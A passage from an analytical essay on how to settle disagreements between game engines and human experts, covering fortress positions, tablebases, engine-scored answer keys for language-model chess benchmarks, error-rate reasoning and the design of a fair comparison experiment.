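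To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and a rule then picks one player's move. The simplest rule picks the player with the highest evaluation. That could easily go wrong if one side has a big material advantage but can't break a fortress, because the highest evaluation is then likely to be the most mistaken. Zahavy and colleagues mostly used a more cautious rule, which picks the player with the lowest evaluation among those within a small margin of the highest. The margin depends on how much uncertainty remains in the searches.

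They tested the team on 53 fortresses and similar positions, including the one Penrose published, to check whether it evaluated them correctly. An ordinary AlphaZero with a reduced training budget solved less than 4 per cent of the set with a million visits. In Penrose's position, which is a draw, its network predicted a win and its search a loss.

The fully trained team had 100 million visits per position. Its members solved two notoriously difficult Penrose positions, but on the whole set, the rule for choosing a player did no better than player 0 alone. If a position counts as solved when any of the ten players solves it, the team solved 4.4 per cent more than player 0. So the rule sometimes failed to choose a player that had the right answer. It did better on the hard positions from Lejeune's forum, solving about 9 per cent more than player 0.

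Training on the misleading positions had a much larger effect. Zahavy and colleagues started some of the reduced-budget AlphaZero's self-play games from the 53 positions, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 96 per cent of them. It reached 100 per cent after further changes, the last of which altered the fifty-move-rule count in the starting positions. That last change probably helped because it brought the draw close enough for the search to find.

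As with the rings, what AlphaZero learned did not carry over well to a new kind of position. When the researchers trained it on a random part of the set, it solved 88 per cent of the rest, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved 12 per cent.

AZ_db also outperformed AlphaZero in ordinary play, by about 50 rating points. The researchers had them play from 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen to give one side a strong advantage, and repeated each pairing 500 times with 400 visits per move. Player 0 alone scored 54.3 per cent against AlphaZero, a lead of 30 points. The team scored 57.2 per cent, a lead of 50 points, when the researchers chose a player for each opening by its results in the other games from that opening. Much of the gain therefore came from player 0 being stronger than AlphaZero. The rest depended on hundreds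 of earlier results from the same opening, which nobody has for a newly composed position.

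## How can a disagreement between an expert and an engine be settled?

Suppose an engine scores a newly composed position at +5 for White, and an expert insists that Black can draw. The checks, from strongest to weakest, are a tablebase lookup, a written strategy that answers every reply, games played out from the position, a longer search, and a second engine of another type. Only the first two can prove who is right.

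### Tablebases and written strategies

If the position has at most seven pieces, a tablebase settles the question once everyone agrees on the rules. It can also help with a larger position if one side claims it can force a small ending. The tablebase gives the result of that ending, leaving only the question of whether the opponent can avoid it.

For larger positions, the expert can write the strategy down. To prove a draw, the expert describes a set of positions that the defender never has to leave, as with the king's two safe squares in the Penrose position. To prove a win, the expert also has to name a quantity that runs out, such as the number of open gaps in the wall that Black was closing against KataGo. Without one, an attacker who always has a good answer might go on answering forever and never win.

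Anyone can then look for a reply that the strategy doesn't answer, and an engine is very good at this even if its score is badly wrong. One rook move refuted Illescas's 2006 argument for a draw. If the strategy is precise and the set of positions is small, a program can check every legal move in each position. A refutation shows only that this strategy fails, so the position may still be a draw for another reason.

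### Playing the position out

If nobody can write out a strategy, the expert and the engine can play the position against each other and then swap sides. If the engine avoids losing from the side it scores as lost, as in the Penrose position, the result is evidence against its score.

One game proves little, since either player may have made a mistake. Suppose the position is a draw, but Black has to find ten difficult moves in a row and finds each with a probability of 80 per cent. Black then draws only 11 per cent of the games, and White has a 32 per cent chance of winning ten games out of ten. Allowing players to take moves back makes the test much better, because the loser can return to the last doubtful moment and try a different move.

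An engine can play both sides and produce many more games, but the results depend on how well that engine plays. In the hand-built position with the gaps in the wall, KataGo often lost as Black despite having a forced win. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) examines similar problems in games that a weakened Stockfish plays against itself. Its second experiment had 30 games for each of 60 combinations of settings. In a sample that small, a side with a true win rate of 50 per cent could easily win anywhere from 32 to 68 per cent of the games. The engine had ten milliseconds per move, so it would also have played better on a faster computer.

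### Searching for longer

More search often corrects a tactical oversight. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used Stockfish 17.1 to evaluate the 960 starting positions of a chess variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. At depth 10, the highest score was +5.89, which would normally mean that White is winning easily, but the highest of 960 scores is likely to be an overestimate. The highest score fell to about +1.16 at depth 15 and +0.81 at depth 30. None of the top three positions at depth 10 was still in the top three at depth 20 or beyond.

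Engine scores don't necessarily converge as the search deepens. The position with the highest score at depth 30 fell from +0.81 to about +0.5 at depth 40, and Barthelemy found no clear sign that it was converging. A search proves a result only if it follows every relevant line to a mate, a draw by rule or a tablebase position.

*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) studies positions that engines consider equal but in which one side consistently does better in human games. It measures how settled an engine's evaluation is by recording the score at depths 12, 16, 20, 25 and 28. The overall variation in the scores helped to distinguish these positions from others, but the change between the last two depths did not. Checking only whether the latest score has stopped moving may therefore miss useful information in the earlier scores.

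### Asking another engine

Agreement between two engines is useful only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 100 positions in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one of those 10,000 positions. But if the second engine repeats 80 per cent of the first one's errors, both are wrong in 80, so its agreement adds almost nothing. Engines can share errors, as when four Go programs all overrated cyclic groups. Stockfish may also repeat some of Leela's mistakes, because it learns from positions that Leela has scored.

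A disagreement between two engines, like a contradiction within one engine, doesn't show which verdict is wrong. But the second engine may suggest a move that the first dismissed, and the expert can then examine it.

An expert can also make small changes to the position and see whether the engine's verdict changes. Zahavy and colleagues noted that Stockfish seemed to have less trouble with some variations of a Penrose position, including one that gave Black much more material. Such comparisons can help show what the engine is missing.

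### The fortress test

*Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) proposes recognising a fortress by checking whether an engine's score stays flat as the search gets deeper. If one side is really winning, a deeper search should reach positions closer to the win, so the score should rise. In a fortress, the score levels off, and several different moves usually get nearly the same score.

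In one example, White can take Black's queen with a knight, and every leading engine of the time did so. Black recaptures and sets up a fortress with a bishop against White's queen. The engine Rybka put White's advantage between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20. Instead of taking the queen, White should have slowly brought the king and knight around to win a pawn on a5.

Guid and Bratko tested the engines Rybka and Houdini on twelve positions that the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky had identified as fortresses in an endgame manual. Both engines' scores levelled off in all twelve. Illescas had suggested much the same test to a colleague from the Deep Blue team. In a message that Friedel published, Illescas wrote that if several of the best moves have exactly the same stable score, "it means there is no win".

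A score that stays flat as an engine searches deeper doesn't prove that a position is a fortress. One of Dvoretsky's positions looks like a fortress, and the scores of Rybka's top moves stay flat up to depth 20. But White wins by advancing a pawn to g4, where either of two black pawns can take it, and then sacrificing a second pawn. With its normal settings, Rybka didn't choose the pawn move even at depth 30. When Guid and Bratko made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, it chose the move at depth 17. They suggest that when the score is flat, users should examine every move separately and look for one whose score is rising, even if that score is still low. In this position, searching every move to depth 12 took less than ten seconds.

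Scores can also stay flat in positions that any club player can win. An older version of Rybka scored every won position with a king and rook against a king at 4.92 unless it could see the checkmate, so it couldn't tell which positions were closer to the win. Guid and Bratko had it play 100 games from positions where it could force mate in 16 moves. Searching ten half-moves ahead, it failed to win 19 within the fifty-move limit. When it searched only two half-moves ahead, its scores did change, and it won every game it played from random positions in this ending.

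A rising score doesn't rule out a fortress. In Rudolph's study, White gives up two bishops while building the wall, so the material count shifts further in Black's favour as the draw gets closer.

The experiment also doesn't measure the test's false alarm rate, because all twelve positions were supposed to be fortresses. Even for real fortresses, twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent. A flat score is a good reason to look for a fortress, but the expert still has to show that the defence holds.

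### When an engine provides the answer key

Researchers often use engine scores to grade other judges' answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared six language models' evaluations of chess positions with Stockfish's. For one set of positions, each with only one legal move, they used a search to depth 12 as the reference and left out any position in which that search found a forced mate.

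In one of them, White's queen on c8 is giving check:

| | King | Queen | Rook | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | h1 | c8 | f1 | a4, d5 |
| Black | g8 | g3 | b2 | f7, g6, h7 |

Black has to move the king to g7. White can then give several more checks, but Black can capture the checking piece each time and is threatening mate next to White's king. Stockfish scored the position at −637 centipawns at depth 12. At depth 18, it found a forced mate for Black in eight moves.

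| Model | Answer | Compared with −637 | Compared with mate in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat | Black forces mate | unsupported | correct |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −1,560 | off by 923 | right winner, no mate |
| GPT-5.1, Kimi K2 Turbo | −900 | off by 263 | right winner, no mate |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | off by 637 | wrong |

The shallow search ranks −900 as the best answer and a forced mate as the worst, and the deeper search reverses that order. The two models gave no explanation, so we can't tell whether they calculated the mate or guessed it, but marking them wrong would be a mistake.

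Hu and colleagues found more such cases when they searched the set again to depth 18. Of the 2,179 answers that didn't claim a mate, 224, or about 10 per cent, concerned positions where there was one. They acknowledge that some of the models' claims of a forced mate may therefore be right. They had also included illegal positions to see whether the models would reject them. Stockfish gave one of these a score of +511, although a position that breaks the rules has no true value.

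Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) describe in detail how they made such an answer key for *ChessQA*, a test for language models. 500 of its 3,500 questions ask for an evaluation. For these, they took each position's deepest Stockfish analysis from a public Lichess database and skipped positions with a forced mate. They then selected 100 positions with scores near each of −400, −200, 0, +200 and +400 centipawns. The model has to choose the closest of these five numbers.

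The model has to estimate Stockfish's evaluation, so the answer key is correct for that task, but it is a poor key for judging who can force a win. If Stockfish scores a fortress at +400, a model that recognises the draw and answers 0 gets no credit. On Stockfish's current scale, +200 and +400 both mean that the favoured side would almost certainly win if Stockfish played itself, so a model can also name the right winner and still be marked wrong. The best model in the study, a 2025 version of GPT-5, answered 40 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing, but it was not necessarily wrong about the winner in the other 60 per cent.

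*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses engine scores in a similar way, but states that these scores are a heuristic and that chess remains unsolved.

### Who is usually right when they disagree?

The answer depends on how the positions were chosen. Suppose an engine misjudges a fraction e of the positions and an expert misjudges a fraction h, and their errors are independent. If the only possible verdicts are "forced win" and "not a forced win", they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. The probability that the engine is right in a disagreement is then

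$$P(\text{engine right}\mid\text{disagreement})=\frac{h(1-e)}{h(1-e)+e(1-h)}$$

The following rates are invented. In ordinary positions, the engine is wrong once in 10,000 and the expert once in 20. In a set built to mislead the engine, the engine is wrong nine times in 10 and the expert is still wrong once in 20.

| | 1,000,000 ordinary positions | 1,000 constructed positions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the engine is wrong | 95 | 855 |
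| Only the expert is wrong | 49,995 | 5 |
| Both are wrong | 5 | 45 |
| Right when they disagree | engine, 99.8% | expert, 99.4% |

Both columns describe the same engine and the same expert. So even if the expert does better than the engine in a long list of positions, the engine can still be right in nearly every disagreement that comes up in practice. When they disagree, the expert is more likely to be right only in a group of positions where the engine makes more mistakes.

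In the constructed set, the expert and the engine agree on 140 positions and are both wrong in 45 of them, or 32 per cent. Anyone who examines only the disagreements will miss these errors.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a position that an engine misjudges may also be hard for people. Even if the expert misjudged 40 per cent of the constructed set instead of 5 per cent, they would still be right in 93 per cent of the disagreements.

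Suppose an analyst doesn't know which kind of position this is, but one position in 1,000 is misleading. At the original rates, the engine is right in about 98 per cent of all disagreements. A locked wall of pawns or a score that has been flat for 30 half-moves is a reason to think the position is one of the exceptions. The expert's confidence alone is a much weaker reason, because experts can be just as confident when they are wrong.

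### An observer who knows when to ask

Tseng and colleagues wanted a definition of robustness for Go programs that allows for their great strength in ordinary play. They call a system *human-robust* if it makes no mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person could reliably correct. More precisely, they imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the system play and may ask a person to make some of its decisions. The system fails if, at some moments, the person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result.

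"Intentionally" excludes lucky corrections, such as a beginner's needless capture that happens to prevent a trap. "Ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and researchers can replace it with amateur or professional skill to make the standard easier or harder. The definition applies only to a stated set of opponents, because otherwise an opponent that resigned whenever a person stepped in could make any program fail.

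Because the observer chooses when to intervene, the player doesn't have to predict the program's mistakes or play better than it throughout the game. But being asked to take over is a hint, since a player called in just before a ring is lost knows that the move probably matters. The observer also never calls the player in to replace a good move with a bad one.

A program can therefore fail this test even if letting people overrule it would make its play worse. At the hypothetical rates for ordinary positions, an expert who overruled the engine in every disagreement would correct 95 verdicts in a million and make 49,995 correct ones wrong. Researchers could also call the person in at random moments when the program is about to play correctly, to find out how much of the person's success depends on the observer.

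Tseng and colleagues report that none of the Go programs they tested is human-robust, because an amateur could defend against the attacks "virtually 100% of the time". The claim is plausible because the saving moves are simple, but the team didn't measure the percentage by having amateurs play the positions. Pelrine analysed the games, so the claim relies heavily on one expert's reading.

### When one expert provides the answer key

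Using a single expert's verdicts as the answer key has the same problem as using an engine's: they can be wrong. Guid and Bratko relied on Dvoretsky for all twelve fortresses, and Pelrine judged which of KataGo's moves were winning in the tests of longer search. Dvoretsky and Pelrine are both strong players, and the positions were fairly clear, but experts do make mistakes, as Illescas did about his own composition.

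The way researchers select positions can make this much worse. Suppose they ask one expert to label ordinary positions and keep only those where the engine disagrees with the label. With the invented rates, the expert would be wrong about 99.8 per cent of the positions kept, so a collection that appeared to show the engine's weaknesses would mostly contain the expert's mistakes.

Something similar happens in tests of language understanding. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed the questions that a chosen model found easy. The remaining questions were harder for other models too, but human annotators had disagreed on an unusually large share of them. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model was used for filtering. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written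 to defeat a particular model, that model's performance suffered most.

Several experts should label each position separately and write down their reasons before discussing it. They can then use an engine to look for exceptions to their arguments. If no tablebase or complete strategy settles the position, researchers can still use it to study disagreement, but they shouldn't count either the experts' or the engine's verdict as an error.

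### A fair experiment

A fair comparison would need positions whose true values are known, either from a tablebase or from a strategy that a program has checked. Some should come from ordinary games, some from attempts to mislead engines, and some from attempts to mislead people. The engine being tested shouldn't be the one used to find the misleading positions.

Each misleading position should be paired with one that looks almost the same but has a different result. For example, Whitaker's ending with a rook against a queen was lost because the rook was unprotected, so the paired position could have a protected rook, if a tablebase confirms that it is a draw. An expert who calls every blocked position a fortress would then get one position in each pair wrong.

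The experts shouldn't know where a position came from, how many of the positions are misleading, or how the engine evaluated them. The organisers should shuffle the positions, keep twins far apart, and ask afterwards whether anyone recognised a position. The positions also have to be new to the engine, since AlphaZero solved nearly all of the 53 fortresses and similar positions after training on them.

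Before choosing a move, each judge would give the probability of a White win, a draw and a Black win. The organisers would need to fix a method for converting engine scores into these probabilities in advance, using a separate set of positions. They could then score each verdict with

$$B=\sum_{i}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here pᵢ is the probability given to result i, and oᵢ is 1 for the true result and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the position is a draw, an expert who gives 80 per cent to a draw and 20 per cent to a White win scores 0.08. An engine that gives 99 per cent to a White win and 1 per cent to a draw scores 1.96, close to the worst possible score of 2. The score rewards a judge for admitting uncertainty, unlike a simple count of right and wrong verdicts.

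The experts and the engine should get the same time, perhaps five minutes per position, with the engine running on a specified computer. Equal time doesn't mean an equal amount of calculation, so the organisers should also record the verdicts after 30 seconds and one minute to see whether one side's lead depends on the time limit.

Estimating an expert error rate of about 5 per cent to within three percentage points would take roughly 200 verdicts for each kind of position. They should come from many experts and cover many positions, because 200 answers about the same few diagrams would be much less informative. Showing that an engine is wrong less than once in 10,000 ordinary positions would take about 30,000 positions without an error. Tablebases can easily supply that many positions for testing the engine, but people couldn't judge them all.

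The organisers should report the results for ordinary and misleading positions separately, because an overall average would depend on how many of each they included. After recording the experts' first verdicts, they could show the experts the engine's score and main line and ask them to judge the positions again. Comparing the two rounds would show how often seeing the engine's analysis leads experts to correct a mistake, and how often it leads them to abandon a correct verdict.
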